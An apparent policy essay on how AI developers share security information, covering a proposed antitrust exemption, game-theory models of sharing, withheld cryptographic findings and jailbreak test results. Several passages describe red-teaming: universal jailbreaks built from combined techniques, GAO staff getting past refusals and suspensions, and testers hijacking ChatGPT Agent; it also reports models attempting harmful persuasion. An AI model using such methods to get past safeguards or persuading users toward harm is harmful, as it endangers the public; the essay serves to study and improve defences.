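The bill contains two exemptions. The first protects organisations that exchange information or "assistance" about a covered risk in good faith. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so Alder could lend Birch an engineer as well as send it a warning. The exemption doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising, boycotting or exchanging information about prices or costs. The second exemption protects agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI. To use it, companies must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

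Both exemptions apply to any "non-Federal entity", so they would protect small start-ups and cloud companies as well as large developers, and probably a clearing house like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed.

Under the bill, a company that receives information would lose its antitrust exemption if it used the information for anything other than AI security or failed to set up reasonable internal controls against misuse. The Forum's list of permitted uses serves the same purpose, but the bill would give companies a legal reason to comply. If Birch showed Alder's jailbreak to its sales staff, it could lose the exemption in a lawsuit over the exchange.

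The exemption is an affirmative defence, which means the company has to prove that it qualifies. Birch would need to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial" part of the action to have another purpose. Birch could still be sued, but it could use the defence to win the case.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the companies from cooperating. If the companies had proved that they qualified for the exemption, the government would have to show that their cooperation was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Showing that it raised prices or reduced the number of products would apparently not be enough.

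An earlier version was stricter on this point. Representative Bob Latta proposed it in June 2026 as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), to be added to another bill. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped both provisions. This gives companies more certainty, which is the point of an exemption, but leaves fewer officials able to stop abuse.

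### The three acts under the bill

The bill would exempt Alder's list of accounts if the malware counted as an offensive cyber weapon or threatened critical infrastructure. The bill is more generous here than the 2015 Act, which explicitly doesn't permit exchanges of customer lists. The CATS Act's list of forbidden exchanges is otherwise similar but omits customer lists.

However, the bill would not cover much of the misuse that developers warn each other about. The Kenyan political tweets and the dating apps with AI personas fit none of the six risks. The bill would not change whether sharing such cases is legal, but a company's lawyers might well become more cautious about anything Congress left out.

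The proposed protection has gaps even for distillation, the sponsors' leading example. Moonshot and MiniMax are commercial companies, and lawyers could dispute whether the Chinese state owns, controls or directs them. Alder could instead rely on the unauthorised access risk, which expressly includes systematic querying to copy a model, but it would have to connect the copying to weapons or one of the other dangers.

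Alder would also have to prove its exclusive purpose. It has an obvious commercial interest in stopping a cheap copy of its model, and a plaintiff would argue that this interest was more than insubstantial. An email from the sales department about lost customers could be damaging evidence.

The bill is least clear about the agreement to ban the same customer. According to a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, boycotts stay illegal. But the bill's ban on boycotts applies only to the exemption for exchanging information. The exemption for delays also covers agreements that limit the "use" of AI, and refusing to serve a particular reseller arguably limits use. Alder and Birch could therefore notify the Justice Department that they planned to cut off a network of resellers, then claim protection under that exemption.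 A court might reject this reading, since the sponsors plainly didn't want to protect boycotts. Cautious companies would therefore probably keep banning accounts separately.

The bill would make the biggest difference to an agreed delay, which is probably illegal now and would become legal. Alder and Birch would have to give notice but wouldn't need approval, so they could begin the delay the next day. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notice would not be public, so customers waiting for a better model might never learn why it was late.

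### The case for an exemption

Supporters mainly argue that legal doubt is the biggest obstacle to sharing. The Just Security article, by two people whose institute advised the sponsors, concedes that current law presumably permits some sharing about AI security. But whether it permits a particular exchange depends on the facts of the case. A researcher who finds a flaw that may affect a competitor has to explain it to a lawyer, who then has to study it, and a busy researcher may not bother. Small companies have fewer lawyers to ask. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI predicted that in-house lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation" between ordinary employees at different companies.

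The existing ways to get legal certainty are slow or poorly suited to this kind of sharing. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a letter stating its view of a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets a joint research project limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, and its notification procedure is meant for formal projects rather than informal exchanges such as a phone call about a new jailbreak.

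Security is another argument for protecting delays. If several American companies have models of similar ability, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them. A company gains little by limiting a new model to trusted customers if a competitor sells an equivalent to everyone, so the companies would need to restrict access together. Just Security suggests that joint restrictions could delay copying, even if they couldn't prevent it.

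Supporters of the bill include groups that agree on little else, among them the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Encode AI, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Google is the only frontier developer on either sponsor's list of endorsers. Encode's co-director argued that if the companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, acknowledged that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill kept that risk small.

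The evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle is weaker than the support for the bill suggests. Much of it comes from developers' employees and lawyers, often speaking off the record, and companies have other, less flattering reasons to keep quiet. Felstead suggested only that fear of regulators might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. Meserole, the Forum's director, gave stronger evidence when he testified that members had avoided discussing how to counter distillation.

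### The case against it

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argued that several existing routes offer them some protection.

The developers' conduct supports him on information exchanges. Since 2024 they have warned each other about jailbreaks, passed on tips about banned users and signed the Forum agreement, all without an exemption. Neither Just Security nor Felstead's two 2026 articles mention anyone who sued over such a warning.

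Another objection is that companies would use an exemption as cover for a cartel. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another opposed even weighing safety against competition, arguing that agencies have no expertise in doing so and that advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment.

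The Chamber's experts make a good case against protecting delays, but their answers have less bearing on warnings about jailbreaks, which they weren't asked about. Several recommended business review letters, which would suit a standing arrangement like the Forum's channel because the companies could get approval in advance.

The issue became much more contentious on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

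Three days later FTC chair Ferguson said, as his personal view, that companies wanting both new regulations and an exemption are asking for barriers that protect them from challengers. He added that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He had voted to keep the 2000 guidelines, so he isn't hostile to every kind of collaboration. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

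On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

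The lawsuit supports arguments both for and against the exemption. Public statements about safety led to a class action within six days, and agency guidance can't remove that kind of risk. But the plaintiffs complained about a slowdown, not about shared warnings, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

The arguments concern two different proposals, an exemption for exchanging information and an exemption for delays. The first would mostly confirm what the law already allows, at little risk to competition, although its benefit is uncertain. Just Security makes a similar point about the 2015 Act, which may not have changed the limits of the law much but made them far clearer. The exemption for delays would legalise conduct that courts would probably condemn, without requiring approval or setting a time limit. A bill with only the information exemption would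 avoid many of the published objections, but it would leave companies unable to jointly restrict access to new models, which some supporters consider necessary to counter distillation.

### Where the bill stands

The CATS Act is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the American Institute of Physics' page on the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026) lists no later action. Supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in that bill.

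The prospects for an exemption have probably worsened since Amodei's proposal. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an exemption to collaborate. The companies asked for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration might still accept a bill limited to sharing information, because it promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

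### Laws the bill wouldn't touch

An American exemption does not apply in other countries. The Forum's members also do business in the European Union, which has its own rules on agreements between competitors. A 2023 EU regulation exempts some joint research and development, and Felstead quotes its reasoning that such work is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. Building a set of test questions together might qualify. A warning about a hacking group isn't research, so it would need a different justification if anyone challenged it. An agreed delay that the CATS Act protected in the United States could still be illegal in the EU or the United Kingdom.

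Export control law is another problem, and Meserole wanted guidance on that too. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if both people work in the same California office. That is why the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's foreign-born staff. If Alder's warning about a controlled model contained enough technical detail, Birch might have to keep it from some of its own security engineers.

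A short jailbreak prompt probably isn't controlled technology. A full account of how a model finds and exploits software flaws is a harder case, and the Forum's members agreed they could share such findings as capabilities of concern. The CATS Act wouldn't settle what counts as controlled technology, because it exempts companies only from antitrust laws.

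## Why developers hold information back

Developers would still have reasons to withhold information even if antitrust law and export controls allowed every exchange. The Frontier Model Forum named several in its May 2026 brief but described no case of any of them. Companies rarely explain why they withheld information, so most evidence of their motives is indirect.

### What a warning can cost the sender

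Alder risks little by warning Birch about a flaw that exists only in Birch's model. But if the same jailbreak works on Alder's model, Birch also learns that Alder's safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts developers, who like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The two also think the bounty programmes' confidentiality terms, which at Anthropic cover even fixed jailbreaks, protect companies' reputations more than public safety. Such terms may not protect a reputation for long, because many jailbreakers refuse them and post their findings on X.

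A company may also keep quiet to protect its lead over competitors. No developer appears to have admitted to this, but two episodes are consistent with it. When OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025, they tested only those already on sale, so neither saw what the other was about to release. In December 2026, the same two companies declined to say exactly when their unreleased models had found certain weaknesses in encryption. Competitors would have learned from the dates how fast those models were improving, but so would hostile governments.

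Written warnings can also become evidence, because plaintiffs in American civil suits can demand the defendant's internal documents. Suppose one developer warns another that a jailbreak produces instructions for a nerve agent, and someone later uses that jailbreak on the sender's model. The message helps to prove that the sender knew about the jailbreak. If the attacker uses the recipient's model instead, the message helps to prove that the recipient knew, so the recipient may not welcome the warning either.

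Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They suggest this fear may partly explain why SpaceXAI never properly answered Barton-Cooper's report about a chemical weapon. An understaffed safety team would explain it equally well. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but backed away from the bill after public criticism. OpenAI evidently worries about lawsuits, but its testimony doesn't show that it has ever kept a warning out of writing. Ignorance is also a risky defence, because a jury may think worse of a developer that avoided finding out about a problem than of one that knew and tried to fix it.

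Privacy is a better reason for holding back, because the people in the records may be innocent. Anthropic left out the names of the scientists in its biology cases for this reason. The 2015 cybersecurity law also requires a company to remove personal details that it knows are not directly connected to a threat before it shares an indicator. Privacy usually justifies sending less about each person rather than sending nothing.

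Developers also guard their detection methods, and the clearest example is Anthropic's undisclosed "behavioral signatures." Sharing a signature privately with one rival is safer than publishing it, but still carries some risk. If Alder and Birch ban the same group within an hour of each other, the group will guess that something it does on both services exposed it. It will change its habits, and Alder will have to find a new way to detect it.

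### The decision as a repeated game

Game theory can show when these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each make one finding per round that would help the other. A round might be a month. The sender of a finding loses c, which includes lawyers' time and any embarrassment, and the recipient gains b, which is larger than c. If both share, each gains b − c per round. If Alder withholds its finding while Birch shares, Alder gains the full b. In a single round, Alder is better off by c if it withholds, whatever Birch does. The same is true of Birch, so neither shares and neither gains anything.

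Repetition changes this because each company can react to what the other did. Suppose each shares until the other fails to, and then never shares again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with the present one. If d is 0.8, a gain of 10 in the next round counts as 8 now. This may be because the company is impatient, or because it sees a 20% chance that the arrangement will have collapsed by then. The round after next has weight d², the one after that d³, and so on.

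If Alder always shares, its total is (b − c)(1 + d + d² + …), which equals (b − c)/(1 − d). If it withholds, it gets b once and nothing afterwards. Alder therefore keeps sharing as long as

(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives b − c ≥ b − bd. This simplifies to bd ≥ c, or **d ≥ c/b**.

With b = 10 and c = 4, sharing continues if d is at least 0.4. A company with a d of 0.5 gets 6/0.5 = 12 by sharing and 10 by withholding, so it shares. If every finding had to pass a legal review that raised the cost c to 9, both companies would still gain 1 per round by sharing, but d would have to be at least 0.9. The company with a d of 0.5 would get only 2 by sharing, so it would take the 10 and the arrangement would end.

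The public jailbreaking competition suggested that the company with the strongest safeguards has the most useful warnings to send. If so, companies are unlikely to exchange findings equally. Suppose Alder sends three findings for each one it receives. At the original cost of 4 per finding, it gains 10 and loses 12 in each round, a net loss of 2. Alder therefore withholds its findings however patient it is, because patience only gives more weight to future losses. Birch gains 30 and loses 4 in each round, so it would like the arrangement to continue indefinitely.

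The example assumes that each company immediately notices when the other withholds something, but in practice Alder can't easily tell whether Birch found nothing this month or kept quiet. If Alder notices a withheld finding only with probability p, Birch saves c now by withholding but risks losing future gains worth d(b − c)/(1 − d). It therefore shares only if c ≤ pd(b − c)/(1 − d). With b = 10 and c = 4, the smallest d that sustains sharing is 0.4 if Alder always notices, about 0.57 if it notices half the time, and about 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. The Forum has published nothing to suggest that its members can check on each other, so the difficulty of detecting withheld findings may matter more than the legal fees.

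The example also omits some reasons to share. Alder's customers are safer if Birch bans the criminals who attack them, and a disaster involving Birch's model could lead to regulation of both companies. Staff at different companies often know each other and think that warning people is right. The example also omits a reason to withhold information, which is that a better-defended Birch might win some of Alder's customers.

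### What economists found about ordinary security

Economists had studied the same problem in ordinary computer security two decades earlier. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that decide how much to spend on security and whether to share what they learn. A firm that receives information from others can reach the same level of security for less money, so it spends less. But without an incentive to share, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending and breaks its promise to share, and the firms invest too little in security.

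This matches the single-round result and adds a danger missing from the Alder and Birch example. Even if both companies share faithfully, Alder may test its own model less because it expects warnings from Birch. Gordon and his colleagues found that sharing can raise or lower overall security, depending on how much firms cut back their own efforts.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, a firm that shares more has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is more valuable when firms are larger and their products are closer substitutes. AI developers are large and sell similar products, so by this reasoning sharing should be especially valuable to them.

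That conclusion probably holds for warnings about stolen access keys or banned hackers, which reveal little about the sender's products. It is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because a warning about one can reveal what the sender will sell next. Both papers are theoretical and concern firms protecting their own systems. When a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon or defraud a pensioner, most of the harm falls on people outside the AI companies. The benefit b that a developer considers is therefore smaller than the benefit to everyone, and developers would share too little even if sharing did not harm their reputation or incur legal fees.

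### Findings too dangerous to pass around

In the game, withholding a finding always hurts the other company, but some findings could do more harm if they spread. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI explained how they were handling one such case (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, researchers at each company were testing unreleased models when they independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these flaws lie in the mathematics itself, no software patch can remove them. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

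The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They decided not to publish their methods, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The other cryptographic findings Anthropic had published that year suggest how it decides what to release. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that affected no system in production. The lattice research Anthropic published on 30 November included an attack that would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems, according to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026).

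| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July: attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher | None at the time | How both attacks work |
| 30 November: a quantum attack on some lattice-based encryption | None without enormous quantum computers | The full mathematics |
| December: weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Some, but not immediate | That the weaknesses exist and which standards avoid them |

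Secrecy about a method for breaking encryption is easier to defend than secrecy about most jailbreaks, because the repair takes much longer than adding a filter. Replacing encryption means changing software and equipment worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on it but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a working method, so publishing the method early would endanger messages that people have already sent.

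Secrecy may not last long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third, possibly outside the United States, could do the same. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the separate discoveries support her argument.

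The public warnings gave little detail. On 2 December the government said that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which doesn't mention any weakness. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government wouldn't name the affected algorithms and that, as he understood it, the experts who knew them had promised to keep quiet. Without those details, rumours spread, including one that Anthropic had broken RSA, a common encryption method.

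Soghoian has a good case for naming the algorithms, at least to the organisations that have to replace them, because their engineers need to know which systems to fix first but don't need the attack itself. But a capable adversary who knew which algorithms were affected might find the weakness much faster. The companies and the government evidently thought so, but they haven't explained their reasoning.

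### The National Security Agency's request

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials feared China might steal the work. It also reported that Google had disclosed progress, though less of it, and that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

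Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. VandeHei found it unclear, but a Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two anonymous sources who said they had. According to the story, Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's work was at a near standstill in November. Reuters gave more detail, so the pauses probably happened. The joint statement doesn't mention them, and it cites Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. That is an odd argument for two companies to endorse if they had just slowed their own research.

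Reuters reports that the NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. The rules could make it harder for rivals to warn each other. If Alder found a weakness in encryption that Birch relied on, it might have to wait for the NSA before telling Birch, and could then tell only Birch's cleared staff. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers American banks may help it read foreign messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

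Anthropic and OpenAI knew enough about each other's work to write a joint statement, but they didn't say whether they had compared the weaknesses or only learned that both had found some. Either would be reasonable. Neither company needs the other's method to replace its own encryption, and every extra copy of a method increases the risk of theft.

### Making it cheaper to share

Most proposals for more sharing reduce c or increase b. Limits on use, like those in the Forum's agreement, and legal protection both reduce c. In the example, an antitrust exemption that made the legal review unnecessary would cut c from 9 back to 4 and the required d from 0.9 to 0.4.

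An antitrust exemption would not stop a victim from using Alder's message of 3 March to show negligence. The 2015 cybersecurity law goes further for the indicators it covers, because it bars lawsuits over sharing them and creates no duty to act on one that a company receives. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to jailbreaks. They should be wary of making the messages themselves unusable in court, because people harmed by a model might then be unable to prove that its developer had ignored a warning.

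Anonymous submission would protect the sender's reputation, but the other companies couldn't tell who had stopped sharing. Suppose that in the game anonymity halves the sender's loss from 4 to 2, but the others notice a withheld finding only one time in ten. The smallest d that sustains sharing is then about 0.71, compared with 0.4 when companies share under their own names and notice every withheld finding. With only six members in the Forum, the others might guess the sender anyway.

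A neutral intermediary could avoid this problem by removing the sender's name while keeping a private count of what each company contributes. NASA has run a similar system for American aviation since 1976. It collects safety reports from pilots and others and removes the names before anyone else uses them, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who filed them. An AI intermediary could also raise b by testing each jailbreak on every member's model and alerting only the companies it affects, so the others wouldn't have to investigate flaws they don't have. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house would do part of this.

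The intermediary could also make unequal exchange worthwhile by charging companies that receive more than they send. In the example, Birch could pay Alder 4 for each of the two findings it doesn't match. Alder's net cost would fall from 12 to 4 per round, so it would share whenever its d was at least 0.4, as in the equal exchange. Birch would still gain 18 per round after paying. Setting a fair price would be difficult because only Alder knows what a warning costs it, and it would have a reason to exaggerate.

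## What has changed as a result of sharing

A fair price for a warning would also depend on what it achieves, and developers have published very little about that. Four results would be good evidence that sharing works, though each could have another explanation.

| Result | What companies would have to publish | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes a flaw after a rival's warning | The flaw, the warning and the fix | The developer was about to fix it anyway |
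| The time from warning to fix gets shorter | The dates of both | Hasty fixes that also block many harmless requests |
| Known jailbreaks stop working on other companies' models | Results from the same jailbreaks, run repeatedly on several companies' models | The jailbreaks were public, so nobody needed a warning |
| Banned users don't turn up at another developer | Matches between companies' account records over time | The users hid better, or moved to a model they run themselves |

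Outsiders could also miss real successes, since a recipient like Birch can act on a warning without telling even the sender.

### The Forum's claim

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum made what is still the broadest claim of success, that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it described none of them. It also promised more updates and lessons over the coming months. The Forum has since released its system for rating cyber jailbreaks, but apparently no figures on the exchange.

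The claim is probably true in a weak sense. Six companies shared jailbreaks for a year, and it would be odd if none of them had found one that worked on its own model and responded. But the claim would be true whether members made five small fixes or fifty large ones. Outsiders could learn a lot if the Forum published how many flaws members fixed after a warning and how long the fixes typically took.

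The brief names aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have worked out how to organise such exchanges, but cites no research on what the exchanges achieved. Results are much easier to judge in aviation than in AI, because crashes are hard to hide and authorities know the number of flights. Researchers can at least see whether accidents became rarer. Nobody has a comparable count of AI misuse, since the most important cases may be ones no developer noticed.

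### Warnings from people who aren't competitors

Developers have been more open about warnings from government testers. OpenAI described how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent.

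Government testers also found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, it was so severe that Anthropic restructured the whole system instead of patching it. This is strong evidence that an outside warning can lead to major changes. But the testers had deeper access than a rival would normally get, so a short message from OpenAI might not have had the same effect.

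The closest example of a dated fix after a rival's warning is the filter that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report. Fable 5 returned with that filter 20 days after Amazon spoke to the White House. Anthropic couldn't offer the model to the public until the government agreed, so the case provides little evidence of how fast a company acts on a private warning.

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, offers a more useful comparison. It tested whether models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalisation, and found that many did so when asked, without a jailbreak. It then gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the companies' newer models tried far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases.

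The improvement didn't last everywhere. FAR.AI later tested the next generation of models for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on the plainly harmful topics, but Gemini had got worse. All three companies had received the same warning, so the difference probably lies in what they did afterwards. However, FAR.AI had no unwarned companies for comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic may already have been working on the problem.

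### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI's jailbreak comparison of July 2026 is the best independent measure of how well the leading developers' safeguards hold up. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

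Timm and colleagues tried the combinations on a small sample of harmful requests, then ran those that did well on the full set of 360, which was divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five areas.

| Model | Developer in the Forum? | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
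|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes (Anthropic) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes (OpenAI) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes (Google) | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | No (SpaceXAI) | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The counts are probably too low. When staff checked 600 answers by hand, the automated graders had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2% of the failures as successes. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which work better against strong safeguards, so a zero doesn't mean that nobody can jailbreak the model.

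Forum membership hasn't brought safeguards to the same level, since almost half of the expert's combinations worked on Google's model and none worked on Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google could have learned from both companies.

A lack of information probably doesn't explain Gemini's result either. The techniques came largely from public forums, code repositories and research papers. According to Timm and colleagues, the defences that would have stopped them are also public, and other developers already use them. Google probably didn't need a confidential warning to learn about the techniques or the defences. It needed to spend the money and effort, and perhaps accept more false alarms, which an information-sharing agreement doesn't oblige members to do.

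But the result can't show that sharing has no effect. Gemini might have done worse without the agreement. FAR.AI also didn't run the same test on models from before March 2025, which would have shown whether the gap between members had narrowed. Grok was the only non-member's model in the comparison, so any difference between it and the others could come from SpaceXAI's own priorities. The test also covers only jailbreaks, so it would miss any benefit from tips about hackers or stolen access keys.

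Sharing could even have helped the two strongest models, but Timm and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, crediting more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic deployed these defences in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, both after the agreement. Anthropic had already published the research behind its filters in February 2025, a month before the agreement, so at least that part of its lead didn't come from the Forum's channel.

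SpaceXAI's record is a reason for caution about attributing members' improvements to sharing. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI made this improvement without the Forum, although Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four areas. If Google had made the same improvement, the Forum could easily have claimed it as a result of sharing.

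FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication so that they could suggest corrections and improve their safeguards. Running the same combinations on Google's next model would be a good test of what that warning achieved.

### Old jailbreaks and newer models

The most reliable way to tell whether known jailbreaks have stopped working is to keep trying them. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI's attackers needed little skill and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. DeepSeek is not a member of the Forum, but its staff could have looked up the jailbreak.

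Even when a jailbreak stops working, that may be a poor sign of progress. Timm and colleagues rewrote the techniques they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. The underlying methods often still worked in a new form. A company could therefore block every jailbreak a rival shared with it and remain nearly as easy to jailbreak as before.

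Google still did worse than OpenAI in more recent tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking competitions, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%.

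If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 12 tries on Neon for an even chance of success, and about 50 on Astra. In practice, an attacker learns from failures, and the developer may notice and ban the account. Gray Swan and FAR.AI measure different things, so their figures can't show whether Google has caught up since July.

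The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, found weaknesses in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. For its report *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO staff posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and got a workable plan for an attack, either with a car bomb or on the electrical grid, from each service in less than 12 hours. Safeguards were triggered every time, leading to refusals, removed text or suspended accounts, and the staff got around them with common techniques. The information wasn't new, but GAO judged that the services had reduced weeks or months of work to hours.

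GAO's finding doesn't contradict FAR.AI's zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. GAO tested in spring, before the release of Fable 5. Its staff could change their approach until they got one plan, while FAR.AI was looking for a fixed method that works on most requests. GAO's test is closer to what a single determined person would do. Three of the four services it tested belong to Forum members.

A shared test that companies and outsiders repeat on every new model would make such comparisons easier. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced one in *Toward a safer future* (2026) on 1 December, along with a classification of risks it developed with Microsoft and Nvidia. The test scores models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. This matters when judging fixes such as Anthropic's new filter,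 which also blocked more harmless coding requests. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and a later version will need to include harder jailbreaks.

### A grade for information sharing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including one called information sharing, which seems at first to match this subject exactly. A panel of seven experts gave the grades, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, just before the dispute over Fable 5.

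| Company | Information sharing | Overall | Forum member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- | No |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | D- | F | No |

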